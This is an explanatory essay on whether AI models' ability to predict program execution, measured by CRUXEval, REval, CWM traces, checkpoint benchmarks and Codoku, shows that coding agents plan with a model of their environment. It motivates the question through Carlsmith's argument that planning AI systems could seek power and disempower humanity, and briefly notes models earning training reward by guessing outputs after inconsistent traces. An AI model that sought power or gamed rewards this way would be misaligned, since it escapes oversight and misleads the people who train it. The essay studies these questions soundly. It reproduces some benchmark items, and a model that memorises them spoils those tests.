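# Does predicting program execution show that AI coding agents plan with a model of their environment?

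## What would count as planning with a model of the environment

A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands in a loop, reading each result before its next action. Many of the models used in such agents can also often predict what a short program will return for a given input without running it, a skill researchers test separately. Some can write out an execution trace, a step-by-step record of which lines ran and what value each variable held afterwards. In 2025 Meta released Code World Model (CWM), a 32-billion-parameter model trained on large numbers of these traces. Being able to predict execution may not mean that a model has an internal representation of its environment, or that an agent built on it uses such a representation to choose its actions.

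The inference matters because one argument about AI risk depends on this kind of planning. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out a six-premise argument that advanced AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, by 2070. They would do so by seeking power and permanently disempowering humanity. The first premise concerns systems with three properties, one of which is agentic planning, meaning that the systems pursue objectives by forming plans and carrying them out, and do so "on the basis of models of the world". In the argument, a system seeks power because its model of the world predicts that power would help it achieve its objectives, so the argument doesn't apply to systems that don't use a model in this way.

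Under Carlsmith's standard, a system that plans uses a model of how actions lead to outcomes, and selects actions whose outcomes rate highly by some criteria. It doesn't need a particular algorithm, and only has to do something close enough to this that predictions made on that assumption come out right. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, qualifies. *Schema* (2026) describes it as combining a learned model of the game's dynamics with tree search, so it consults the model by design. Carlsmith leaves open whether AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft with long and flexible strategies, qualifies. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request does not qualify on that ground alone, since it isn't writing the plan to choose its own actions.

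In a February 2025 essay, Carlsmith split this last point into two requirements: a system must be capable of planning, and planning must drive its behaviour in the case at hand. In a footnote, he adds that existing AI agents meet both, "at least in weak forms", but this is an opinion and he gives no measurement to support it. Coding agents are well suited to such a measurement because every command they run leaves a record and an interpreter can check any prediction about a program.

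### Execution as a sequence of states and actions

The phrase "world model" has no settled meaning. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, lists predictive dynamics models, video generators and learned simulators among the things that go by the name, and notes that one can even read a policy, the rule by which an agent picks actions, as implicitly containing a model. On a reading that loose, any competent agent has a world model and there is nothing left to ask. A narrower definition, which the survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) puts at the core of the idea, can actually fail: given the current state and an action, a world model predicts the next state. In symbols,

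$$s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action, and $p$ gives the probability of each possible next state. Where only one outcome is possible, $p$ reduces to an ordinary function from state and action to next state, the transition function.

Program execution fits this scheme well. Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging Code World Models*, treats the executed statement as the action and the runtime configuration (the values of the variables and the point reached in the code) as the state. One important oddity is that nobody chooses the actions, since the program text and the current state determine which line runs next. A model like CWM has to predict both that line and the state that follows it. Learning to do this means learning to continue an execution record correctly, which involves no decision about what would be good to do.

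### One function, two routes to the answer

*CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) includes a small function, `f(a, b)`, and its completed trace in a prompt as an example for the model to imitate. The function sets `y = a`, loops over `i` from 0 to $b - 1$, adding `y * i` to `y` on each pass, and then returns `y`.

For f(1, 3), `y` starts at 1 and the loop makes three passes.

| i | y before | y * i | y after |
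|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The function returns 6. Following the states in this way is what an interpreter does, and what a trace-trained model imitates.

There is a quicker way. Adding `y * i` to `y` is the same as multiplying `y` by $1 + i$, and as `i` runs from 0 to $b - 1$ the multipliers are 1, 2, and so on up to $b$. So for any whole number $b \geq 0$,

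$$f(a, b) = a \times b!$$

and f(1, 3) is 1 × 6. A model that recognises the factorial can answer correctly without ever holding the intermediate value 2. (It could also have memorised the answer, which Meta's report prints.)

A good programmer would also recognise the factorial, and would understand the function better for it. But using the formula doesn't always give the same result as executing the code. In Python, `range(-2)` is empty, so f(5, -2) returns 5, while the factorial of −2 is undefined. For f([7], 3), where the first argument is a list, the formula gives the correct return value, a list of six sevens. Someone relying on it would still miss a change in the program's state, because `y = a` makes both names refer to the same list, so the caller's list also grows to six elements.

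### Predicting, representing, using

When people say that a model "understands what code does", they may mean any of three things.

People who say that a coding agent has a model of its environment may mean only that it correctly predicts what a program will do. We can check this by running the program and comparing the result with the prediction. Benchmarks such as CRUXEval, a collection of short Python functions, do roughly that. Asking for the whole execution trace makes the test stricter, because a formula such as $a \times b!$ can give a program's final result but not its intermediate values, but it still tests only what the agent writes.

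They may mean that the model represents the state of the execution internally, so that its activations encode that `y` is 2 after the second pass. Right answers can't establish this, as the factorial shows. Researchers look for it with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a given piece of information from a network's activations. A successful probe is still weak evidence, because the information may be present without the network using it. A better experiment alters the activations and checks whether the answer changes as it would if `y` had been different. Written reasoning, the text a model produces before its answer, is a further complication, because a model that has written "after the second pass y is 2" may need to hold little of the state internally.

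Or they may mean that an agent uses its predictions to choose what to do. Carlsmith's condition requires this claim, and neither of the others implies it. The reason is fairly plain in Zhu's formalism. A policy gives the probability of an action given the history and the task, while a world model gives the probability of what comes next given an action. Both are conditional distributions derivable from a single joint distribution over actions and observations, and one language model can compute both. The model continues with an action when the transcript stops after the environment's reply, and can continue with a predicted reply when it stops after an action. But it need not use predicted replies to choose its actions.

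Suppose a bug report says f(1, 3) should return 24, and an agent correctly changes `range(b)` to `range(b + 1)`. The agent may have worked out that a fourth pass would take `y` from 6 to 24 and chosen this edit over others for that reason. It may have produced the most common repair for a loop that stops one short, after training on thousands of similar examples. Or it may have tried something else, watched the tests fail and tried again. The patch is the same in all these cases, and so is the score on a benchmark that checks only whether the final tests pass.

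To distinguish habit from forecasting, an experimenter needs a case where they would lead to different actions. If the target in the report is 12 instead of 24, the extra pass overshoots, and an agent that works out the result beforehand won't make that edit. Under Carlsmith's "close enough" standard, such behaviour counts as evidence of planning even if nobody has located a search procedure inside the network.

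Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, propose a related test, which they have not yet run. They would inject different kinds of error into the output of an agent's tools and check whether the agent's response depends on the kind of error. They call the behaviour "model-free" if the agent repeats the failing call, and "model-based" if it detects the type of error and switches strategy. Model-based behaviour is meant to come from simulating consequences before acting, but the criterion for it looks too easy to meet, because an agent could pass without simulating anything if it had a fixed table with one response for each type of error.

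There is already some evidence that a model can have planning ability and not use all of it when it acts. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) gave models 50 planning tasks in plain language and checked every action against a hidden formal model, which specifies which actions are possible in each state and what they lead to. When asked for a complete plan in advance, the best configuration solved 78% of the solvable tasks. When the models had to act step by step through tools, success fell for every model, to at most 40%. The interactive version can't be harder in principle, because an agent could fetch the task description, work out the whole plan and then carry it out. Instead, the agents changed the state far more often than they inspected it, and most failed episodes ended with an action that was impossible in the current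 state. These were not software tasks, and one of the four models was the older Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so the percentages are a poor guide to coding agents at the end of 2026.

An agent can also plan without predicting well. If it acts on a bad forecast, it is still planning; Carlsmith puts the demand for reasonable accuracy into a separate condition, strategic awareness. DreamerV3, which *Schema* mentions, is a borderline case. It learns its behaviour entirely from trajectories simulated in a neural world model, but the resulting policy can act without looking ahead at the moment of decision. Carlsmith's wording leaves open whether such a policy acts "on the basis of" a model.

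### From a function to a repository

In *Code World Model*, Jacob Kahn (2025), who worked on CWM at Meta, draws a parallel between programs and agents. For a program, the state is the data and the action is an execution step. For an agent, the state is its current environment and the action might be a shell command. An ordinary coding agent reasons about the problem, acts, reads the real feedback and tries again if it has to. An agent with a world model could first imagine the command and its result, and wait to run the real command until it was ready. Kahn presents this as a way to reduce real interactions. It also shows why success at coding tasks is weak evidence of planning, since an agent that can easily get real feedback can run a command and read the result instead of predicting it.

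The main limit of the parallel is how much the agent can see. In a trace of f, every local variable is available at every step. But a coding agent's environment also includes files it hasn't opened, running processes, particular versions of installed dependencies, tests it may never see, and users who wanted something slightly different from what they wrote. Zhu's formalism accounts for this by separating the state from the observation, which may show only part of the state, and by having the agent choose actions based on its whole history of actions and observations. The agent then has to guess the current state to predict the next one.

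Meta's trace data leave most of this out. The CodeGen Team's traces of Python functions record local variables but disregard global variables and external side effects, through which a program interacts with the rest of the machine. A model could score perfectly on functions like f and still be unable to predict what installing a package will do to a half-broken repository.

An agent can also take actions only to gather information. In the agent data that Meta collected, the agent could create a file, edit a file, run a shell command, or view and navigate inside a file. Viewing a file doesn't change the repository, only what the agent has seen. Planning in such a setting includes deciding when to look, and practice at predicting the next line of a function never requires that decision.

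Developers have begun to train models to predict these wider environments. Meta's agent data include the environment's responses, and *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model that simulates seven kinds of environment, including terminals and software engineering. This brings prediction closer to the agent's real circumstances, but it doesn't show that the agent plans with those predictions, since an agent may never query even an excellent simulator.

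### Two things called a code world model

The literature uses "code world model" for two different things. Meta uses it for a neural network trained to predict the effects of executing code. Dainese and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models*, had already used it for a program that a language model writes to imitate an environment and that a planner runs to see where actions lead. They hoped to benefit from language models "without directly predicting the environment dynamics with them", which is close to the opposite of Meta's approach. The abbreviation "CWM" is ambiguous too, since Lehrach, in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, uses it for an executable program that a language model writes from a game's rules and some example play.

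Some surveys, such as *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), distinguish transitions that a network predicts in a forward pass from transitions that code executes deterministically. Others do not make this distinction. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes code world models as executable programs and then lists Meta's network as strengthening that line of work. *Code World Model* (2026) uses the same name for a different system, in which a coding agent governs a visual world through persistent code and a video model renders the result.

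"Written world model" is a clearer name for the program that an agent writes to imitate its environment. Distinguishing this program from the network matters because the evidence that a prediction informed an action is very different for each. A written world model is a file, so anyone can read its rules and run it against the real environment, and a log of the planner's calls will show whether the planner called the program before acting and what result came back. When a network picks an action, any prediction that contributed to the choice is hidden in the computation that produced the action, unless the agent wrote the prediction down first.

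## Benchmarks of outputs and intermediate values

The first large benchmark for predicting program execution tested models only on the inputs and outputs of short functions. Later benchmarks also test them on values partway through a run.

### CRUXEval

Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024) designed *CRUXEval* to test execution rather than arithmetic or memory, with problems that a good programmer could solve in a minute or so without notes. They gave Code Llama 34B, an open model from Meta, the name of a standard Python method such as `str.zfill`, and asked it for a function that used the method, along with five test inputs. Repeating this with 69 methods produced 102,000 functions, which the researchers ran to get the true outputs. They kept functions that were 75 to 300 characters long, used all their arguments, finished within two seconds and gave the same result every time. They excluded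 any that imported anything, used floating-point numbers or combined two large integers. From the remaining functions they drew 800 at random, each 3 to 13 lines long.

Every function comes with one input and its output, which gives two tasks. In output prediction, the model predicts what the function returns for the input. In input prediction, it has to find an input that produces the output, and any input that works counts as correct.

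In one item, the function `f` takes a list called `nums` and stores its length as `count`. A loop then counts `i` up from `-count + 1` to −1, and each pass appends `nums[i]` to the list. The function then returns the list.

The task is to say what `f([2, 6, 1, 3, 1])` returns. Since `count` is 5, `i` runs from −4 to −1, and a negative index in Python counts back from the end of the list. But each pass makes the list longer, which changes the position that a given negative index refers to.

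| i | Element read | nums afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 6 | [2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6] |
| −3 | 3 | [2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3] |
| −2 | 6 | [2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3, 6] |
| −1 | 6 | [2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3, 6, 6] |

GPT-4 answered [2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 1, 3, 1]. This would be correct if the code appended a second copy of every element of the original list except the first. That is a plausible summary of the function, but it leaves out a change in the program's state.

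GPT-4 was the best of the 20 models that Gu and colleagues tested. Answering directly, it predicted 63% of outputs and 67% of inputs correctly. When prompted to reason step by step first, it reached 81.9% and 74.8%. It still failed all ten attempts on 54 of the output tasks. On one of them, its output treated 6173 as less than 1000.

The researchers also fine-tuned Code Llama 34B on nearly 140,000 similar samples, half of which used the benchmark's own functions with different inputs. The model matched the accuracy of GPT-4's direct answers, but levelled off below 70% on both tasks. Training on a function evidently wasn't enough for the model to run it reliably on new inputs.

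Gu and colleagues compared CRUXEval scores with scores on HumanEval, a set of 164 problems in which a model writes a short Python function from a description. Extra training on data generated by OpenAI's models turned Code Llama 34B into WizardCoder 34B and raised its HumanEval score from 53.7% to 73.2%. On CRUXEval, no model trained this way, including WizardCoder, did significantly better than Code Llama 34B. The small model Phi-1 beat most larger models on HumanEval but was among the worst on CRUXEval. Among models without this kind of training, the two scores tended to rise together, so the abilities are related. But a model can get much better at writing functions while hardly improving at predicting what they do, which is a reason not to treat an agent's good patches as evidence of good predictions.

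### Other languages and newer models

In *CRUXEVAL-X*, Xu, Cao and colleagues (2024) extended the benchmark to 19 programming languages, including Python. They converted the test cases by rule, had language models translate the functions, and ran each translation against its test. When a translation failed, the models used the error messages to repair it. This left at least 600 functions in every language. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models they tried, scored around 70%. Models did worst in Racket, a relative of Lisp.

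Phi-1 and Phi-1.5, two small models trained only on Python, correctly predicted 16% to 26% of outputs in the other languages, compared with 25.6% in Python. They may have learned something about execution that doesn't depend on Python's syntax. But with scores this low, many of the correct answers could come from items where a model can guess the output from the constants and the names of familiar operations, which are still there after the code is translated. A model that scored 90% in Python and kept that score in a language it had never seen would be stronger evidence that it had learned something general about execution.

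CRUXEval is now close to solved. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) tested three proprietary models on 684 of its programs and measured output accuracies of 99.12% for GPT-5.2, 99.10% for Gemini 3 Pro and 96.78% for GPT-5 Nano. *CWM* reports that the CWM model, though much smaller than the leading ones, gets 94.0% with ordinary written reasoning and 88% by predicting the full trace.

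Scores near 100% leave little room to tell good models apart. The test's functions have also been public since January 2024, and Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Codoku* that each round of training makes it more likely that models have absorbed a fixed set of public programs. A score of 99% on the original inputs shows that the old failures on simple code are mostly gone, but not how much of the improvement would carry over to programs the models haven't seen.

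### Asking about the middle of a run

In *Reasoning Runtime Behavior of a Program with LLM*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced REval, a benchmark based on how people debug. A developer who suspects a line wants to know whether it ran, what it did to the variables and where execution went next. REval contains these questions about chosen statements, along with questions about the program's output. They built its 3,152 problems from HumanEval and from ClassEval, a set of Python classes, and tested 15 models from 2023 and early 2024.

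| Question about a run | Average of 15 models | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Does this statement run? | 61.0% | 88.4% |
| What value and type does this variable have after it? | 35.6% | 71.4% |
| Which statement runs next? | 19.4% | 57.7% |
| What is the output? | 61.8% | 82.6% |

In one of the paper's examples, models had to predict which line runs after `largest = max(largest, j)`. That line is in a function that finds the largest prime factor of `n` by trying every `j` from 2 to `n`, and it runs whenever `j` is a prime factor. For an input of 15, it runs when `j` is 3 and again when `j` is 5. The loop has further to go both times, so execution returns to the `for` line. GPT-4 Turbo predicted this correctly, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and CodeLlama-34B-Instruct chose `return largest`, which is the next line in the source code.

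Some models predicted outputs much more accurately than next statements. StarCoder2-7B got 63.9% of outputs right but only 5.0% of next statements, so for most of its correct outputs it can't have correctly predicted the path of execution. Part of this gap may exist because people rarely write down which line runs next, so models had seen few examples of the task. Output scores also depend on the wording of the prompt. On the same programs and models, *CodeMind* (2024) reports higher output accuracy than REval for every model, and attributes this to a prompt with a better example and instructions.

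Chen and colleagues also scored whether a model's four answers were consistent with each other. They ordered the questions as in the table, assuming that each requires the knowledge needed for the one before. A model gets 1 point for an item if all four answers are right, 1/2 if only the first three are, 1/4 if only the first two are and 1/8 if only the first is. Any other pattern, such as a right output after a wrong variable value, scores 0. The Incremental Consistency score is the average across items, scaled to 100. GPT-4 Turbo scored 42.5, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 20.6, and the 15 models averaged 10.3.

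These scores can be low because of inaccuracy as well as incoherence. A model that gets all four answers wrong scores zero, even though its answers are consistent with the assumed order. If a model's four answers were independent, the chance of each pattern of right and wrong answers would be the product of the chances of the individual results. For GPT-4 Turbo, the chance of getting only the first two right would be 0.884 × 0.714 × 0.423 × 0.174, where the last two factors are the chances of a wrong answer. With the weights applied, the four patterns that earn points would contribute 30.1, 3.2, 1.2 and 0.2, or about 35 in total, compared with an actual score of 42.5. For CodeLlama-7B-Base, the same calculation gives about 4, and the actual score was 4.0. So in the weaker model, getting the output right had no visible connection with getting the steps right. In GPT-4 Turbo there was some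 connection, though not a strong one, and part of it may only reflect that an easy program makes all four questions easier.

The assumed order is also too strict. A model that recognises a formula, such as the factorial function, can know the output without knowing an intermediate value, and that is not incoherent. A clearer inconsistency appears in a CRUXEval item where the function strips trailing a's from a string and then trailing e's. GPT-4 predicted that "xxxxaaee" would become "xxxx". The correct output is "xxxxaa", because the a's are not at the end of the string when the function tries to strip them. Yet when asked for an input that gives "xxxxaa", GPT-4 correctly offered "xxxxaae", an answer that depends on the order of the two steps, which its output prediction had ignored.

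### Right answers with wrong steps

Reasoning models write out their steps, which should make such clashes easier to find. In *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025) tested four of them on 427 programs, each with 12 inputs that included boundary cases and invalid inputs. Accuracy ranged from 85% to 98%. The researchers read the reasoning behind the wrong answers and sorted the errors into nine categories, including miscalculation, bad indexing, skipped statements and misjudging what a built-in function does. Supplying reliable intermediate results from a tool corrected 58% of the miscalculations.

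They analysed only the failures, though, so their categories leave out models that skipped a statement and still reached the right output. That case matters most here, and *CRUXEval*-style scoring can't detect it either. *What I cannot execute, I do not understand* (2025) goes a little further by reporting process accuracy separately from outcome accuracy for models trained to predict traces. Most of the models' remaining errors on CRUXEval involved indexing or string manipulation.

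Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning*, treat the problem as one of incentives. If training rewards only the final output, a model can earn the reward by guessing it after an inconsistent trace. Their method, CodeThinker, has the model divide a program into blocks and state the variables after each one. For a trace in the required format, the reward for the process is

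$$R_{\text{proc}} = 2 \cdot \frac{\sum_{t} w_t \prod_{j \le t} \delta_j}{\sum_{t} w_t}$$

where $\delta_j$ is 1 if block $j$ and the variables after it match the real execution and 0 if they don't, and $w_t$ is a weight that grows with the complexity of block $t$. The product means that one wrong state cancels the credit for every later block. A correct final output earns up to 2 further points, but only when $R_{\text{proc}}$ has reached its maximum of 2.

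With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct as the starting model, CodeThinker averaged 82.57% on three sets of output-prediction tasks. CodeReasoner, an earlier method that rewards only the final answer, averaged 79.20%. The methods also differ in how they sample answers and lay out the traces, so the gap can't be attributed to the reward alone.

Even this reward doesn't force a model to execute a program one step at a time. Qin and colleagues illustrate their format with a function that adds the numbers from 0 to 999 in a loop and then doubles the total. CodeThinker treats an outermost loop as one block, so the model has to state the total after the loop, 499500, but not the running totals. The model could calculate that total with the formula 1000 × 999 / 2 and pass every check.

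### Longer runs and checkpoints

*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (October 2026) tests both outputs and intermediate values on much longer runs. Its 400 cases use 371 programs in Python and C++. Of these cases, 340 run solutions to hard programming-contest problems (318 from LiveCodeBench and 22 from CodeContests), and 30 run textbook algorithms. The other 30 run a single routine from NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, on different graphs.

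Each case has four tasks. In two of them, the model predicts the final output of the same source code, once for an input that produces a shorter run and once for an input that produces a longer one. In the other two, it predicts the values of several variables at a checkpoint during the longer run. One checkpoint is at a set iteration inside a loop, and the other is immediately after the loop ends. The researchers ran everything beforehand to confirm that the checkpoints were reachable and the answers stable. They selected the cases without looking at how well the models did.

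The program in the published example reads a string of zeros and ones and counts the substrings that reduce to 1 under NAND, a logical operation that gives 0 only when both inputs are 1.

A loop takes the characters one at a time. On each pass, the program sets `dp1` to the number of substrings ending at the current character that reduce to 1, and adds it to a running total, `ans`. If the character is 0, `dp1` is the number of substrings ending at the previous character. If the character is 1, `dp1` is one more than the number of substrings ending at the previous character that reduce to 0. At the end of the pass, the program copies `dp1` into `cnt1` for the next pass.

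On the short input, 00110, the program makes five passes through the loop and prints 9. The long input is 01 repeated to a length of 1,002 characters, and the program prints 251502. The first checkpoint on the long input comes after 501 passes, when `ans` is 63250 and `cnt1` and `dp1` are both 500. After the loop, `ans` is 251502 and `cnt1` and `dp1` are both 2.

Working through 1,002 passes by hand would be miserable, but it isn't necessary. The first eight passes on the long input go like this.

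| Pass | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dp1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| ans | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 12 | 18 | 20 |

On even passes `dp1` is always 2, and on odd passes from the third onwards it rises by 2 each time. After $2m$ passes, therefore,

$$\text{ans} = m(m+1)$$

With $m = 501$ this gives 251502. For the checkpoint after 501 passes, $m$ is 250 and the next value of `dp1`, which is 500, is added to give 250 × 251 + 500 = 63250. So a model that worked through eight passes and noticed the pattern could answer all three of the harder tasks. It would predict the program's state correctly, but its answers wouldn't show that it had carried the variables through the loop, and the benchmark grades only the answers.

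The researchers tested four models in a total of seven settings. Three models ran once with high reasoning and once with reasoning off, and GLM 5.3 ran only with high reasoning. For GPT-5.6 Sol, "off" was the provider's minimal setting, so it may still have reasoned a little. The models had no tools and could not execute code, and every task began in a new session. The researchers calculated accuracy on completed responses.

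| Model and reasoning setting | Short run, output | Long run, output | State inside loop | State after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| GLM 5.3, high | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, off | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |
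| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, off | 12.2% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Every model with high reasoning does worse on longer runs than on short ones, and worse still on the states inside the loop. Qwen3.8-27B trails GPT-5.6 Sol by only 11 points on short runs, but by 49 points on those states.

The comparison between short and long inputs is the cleanest because the source code is identical. Across 2,397 such pairs in Python, switching to the longer input turned a right answer into a wrong one 528 times and a wrong answer into a right one 147 times. Accuracy therefore fell by 15.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 12.1 to 20.1. The counts were 339 and 26 with high reasoning, and 189 and 121 in the settings without it. Those weaker settings missed so many of the short runs that they had fewer right answers that could turn wrong.

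GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning correctly answered 6 of the 120 tasks on the NetworkX routine, none of them about intermediate state, and the other six settings answered none. The routine is the only library code in the benchmark, so it is the closest to what a coding agent works with, but the paper warns against taking this single routine as typical of library code.

### What the drop in accuracy can show

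*Exact output* scores can't establish that models lose track of the state as a run gets longer. The paper states that its gaps "do not isolate trace length or an internal state-tracking mechanism". A longer input can also send the program down different branches, produce bigger numbers and require a longer answer, and any of these could cause errors even if the number of steps had no effect. The checkpoint tasks change more things, because they add code to the program, refer to a particular moment in the run and require several values in JSON, a structured text format. A model that gets one variable wrong fails the whole task.

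Across all cases, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly predicted 77.0% of the long-run outputs and 63.5% of the states after the loop. In the NAND program, the final output is `ans`, which is already one of the three values at the second checkpoint, after the loop. Shortcuts would explain the gap if the model often worked out the result without the other variables. The gap could also arise because predicting three values offers more chances of a mistake than predicting one.

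The researchers looked for a more direct sign that models struggle to keep track of a program's state. They measured the size of the state, $|S_t|$, at every observed step and added up the sizes over the run.

$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{T} |S_t|$$

If a model updates the whole state at each step and sometimes makes a mistake, errors should become more common as $L$ grows. The raw Python data mostly showed this pattern. But once the analysis controlled for task, program group, model setting, run length and peak state size, doubling $L$ multiplied the odds of an error by 0.86, with an interval from 0.73 to 1.01. This result doesn't support the idea that $L$ adds to the errors, but it is only weak evidence against it, because $L$ is so closely correlated with run length and peak state size that their effects are hard to separate. A standard measure of how many branches a program contains had no consistent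 relation to errors.

In a small side experiment on the causes of failure, the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol a true fact about each of 12 difficult programs, such as a recurrence that its variables obey. This raised the number of correct answers from 24 to 26 out of 36 when the model gave only the output, but left it at 24 when the model also had to explain its answer. In some of the failures, the model stated the recurrence correctly and then made mistakes in arithmetic, tracking values or copying. Those failures, at least, didn't come from misunderstanding what the program did. Twelve programs are too few to show how common this is.

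The best of these models predicts the output of contest-level code about nine times in ten on short runs, and recovers intermediate values about two times in three on long runs. These scores show real predictive ability, well beyond GPT-4's on functions of a dozen lines, but the predictions are too unreliable for an agent to trust over many steps without checking.

### With and without written reasoning

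The largest differences in the October results come from the reasoning setting. On the same 1,600 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 74.8% with high reasoning and 25.2% with minimal reasoning. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 63.8% to 8.6%, and Qwen3.8-27B from 39.4% to 6.3%. Inside a loop, GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 65.5% to 7.8%. More reasoning almost certainly raises scores, but the figures don't isolate the effect of written steps, because the providers' settings aren't equivalent and high reasoning also uses more computation.

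Earlier models benefited less evenly. Gu and colleagues found that step-by-step prompting raised GPT-4's output score on CRUXEval by about 19 points but didn't help Code Llama 13B. In REval, it raised CodeLlama-7B-Instruct's accuracy at predicting the next statement from 10.8% to 21.4% but lowered its output accuracy from 62.6% to 55.8%. Chen and colleagues suspect that output accuracy fell because mistakes in the model's written steps carried through to its answers.

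When a model needs written steps, the text may be storing much of the program's state. Correct answers without written steps would be better evidence of an internal representation, but the models mostly couldn't give them on these tasks. They could still represent some of the state. Even 46.2% accuracy on short-run outputs with minimal reasoning is far above chance, since the answers are exact strings and numbers. There are also theoretical reasons to expect a network to need written steps for long computations, even if it represents each step well.

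The results with reasoning are probably more relevant to agents, since many agents write before they act. An agent with enough room to write could predict quite a lot, but we can't tell from these tests' scores whether it uses that room to predict.

### When the agent can run the program

All of these benchmarks stop being meaningful tests of prediction once a model has an interpreter. Li and colleagues gave CRUXEval to GLM 5.2 running in a coding agent, and it solved all 1,600 tasks, each within five minutes. This result is almost no evidence about the model's ability to predict, because an agent can find an output by running the function and search for an input by trial and error.

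The Codoku benchmark is designed to make reasoning about execution necessary even for an agent with tools. The agent gets a program with blanks in place of some variable names, constants and operators. It has to fill them so that the program follows a prescribed path and returns a prescribed value. In a simplified example, `a` starts at 10 and `b` at 20. The program sets `c` to the negative of one constant, adds another constant to one variable, and has to return 1,050 as the value of `a + 2 * b + c`. The available constants are one 500 and two 0s. Without any addition, the result would be 50 + `c`. Adding 500 to `b` raises it by exactly 1,000, so `c` must be 0. An agent can work out these important values before running anything. The full toy puzzle has 16,200 possible fillings, of which six are valid, and even the benchmark's "small" puzzles have around $10^{72}$ possible fillings.

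Claude Opus 5 solved 63% of the 300 puzzles and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 58%. Each puzzle had a limit of one hour, $15 and 128 requests to the model. GPT-5.6 Sol did best on the large puzzles, solving 54%. The three open-weight models solved 28% to 30% overall.

The agent can't run an incomplete program, so Li and colleagues argue that tools can't replace reasoning here. But it can run the program once it has filled in every blank, and the checker then identifies the constraint it broke, so their claim is a little too strong. Depending on the model and puzzle size, 3% to 55% of the successful runs involved revising a rejected attempt, and up to 15% used a constraint solver. There are too many possibilities for blind search to work, however, and in 14% to 67% of the successful runs, the agent worked out values algebraically from the constraints. These figures are rough because they come from matching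 keywords in the agents' records. Even so, these results come closer than any others in this group of benchmarks to showing an agent working out a program's state in order to decide what to write. The puzzles were designed to require this, but an agent fixing an ordinary bug can usually run the code to see its state.

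## Tests that change the program or the rules of the language

A model can score highly on familiar code by applying the rules of the language line by line, or by recognising code that resembles its training data. Researchers try to tell these apart by changing the program or the rules of the language and checking whether the model still predicts correctly.

One kind of test rewrites a program so that it looks different but behaves the same. A model that applies the rules of the language should predict the same output for both versions. The other kind keeps the familiar symbols, states new rules for them, and checks whether the model follows those rules. A model that relies on familiar patterns should struggle with both, because the rewrite removes the patterns and the new rules make them lead to wrong answers.

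### Rewriting a program without changing its behaviour

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, rewrote programs in five ways, which they illustrate with a function that adds up the even numbers in a list. They renamed its variable `sum` to `uoWIfiQc`, changed `n % 2 == 0` to `0 == n % 2`, swapped the two branches of the `if` statement and negated its condition, converted the `for` loop into a `while` loop, and moved the loop's last pass to after the loop.

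In another of their examples, a function starts with a set `arr` that contains only the number 1, adds numbers while the set has fewer than `n` elements, and then returns the sum. If `n` is 1, the loop never runs and the function returns 1. Qwen2.5-Coder wrote that the loop would run once and answered 3, then corrected itself when told that it was wrong. SemCoder, a model trained to describe execution in words, was right the first time. When the researchers renamed `arr` to `eAJMfVcq`, both models failed, even after five rounds of feedback. Renaming a variable doesn't change any step of the execution, so it's hard to see why it would make a model fail if the model was following the steps.

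Across nine models and two benchmarks, CRUXEval and LiveCodeBench, rewriting the programs reduced performance by up to 70%. Moving part of a loop outside it reduced performance most, but that result is ambiguous because the new version is longer and has more conditions to track. Renaming variables is a cleaner test, and it consistently changed the models' predictions. However, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska cite earlier research showing that variable names also affect how well people understand code.

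Experts also read the reasoning behind correct predictions, whereas Abdollahi and colleagues studied only wrong answers. Models trained for code gave a correct prediction after flawed reasoning in 10% to 50% of cases, depending on the model. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 were almost always right, with sound reasoning, but had some of the largest drops in accuracy when the programs changed. LiveCodeBench dates from 2024 and both models came out at the end of 2025, so their training data may have included its programs.

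Spiess and colleagues ran a similar test on CRUXEval. They restructured the programs, for example by swapping operands or adding code that never runs. In a separate condition they renamed the variables, using common names from 50 Python projects instead of random letters.

| Model | Original | Restructured | Renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 95.8% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 76.4% | 75.8% |
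| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2% | 87.9% | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 66.1% | 61.7% | 61.3% |

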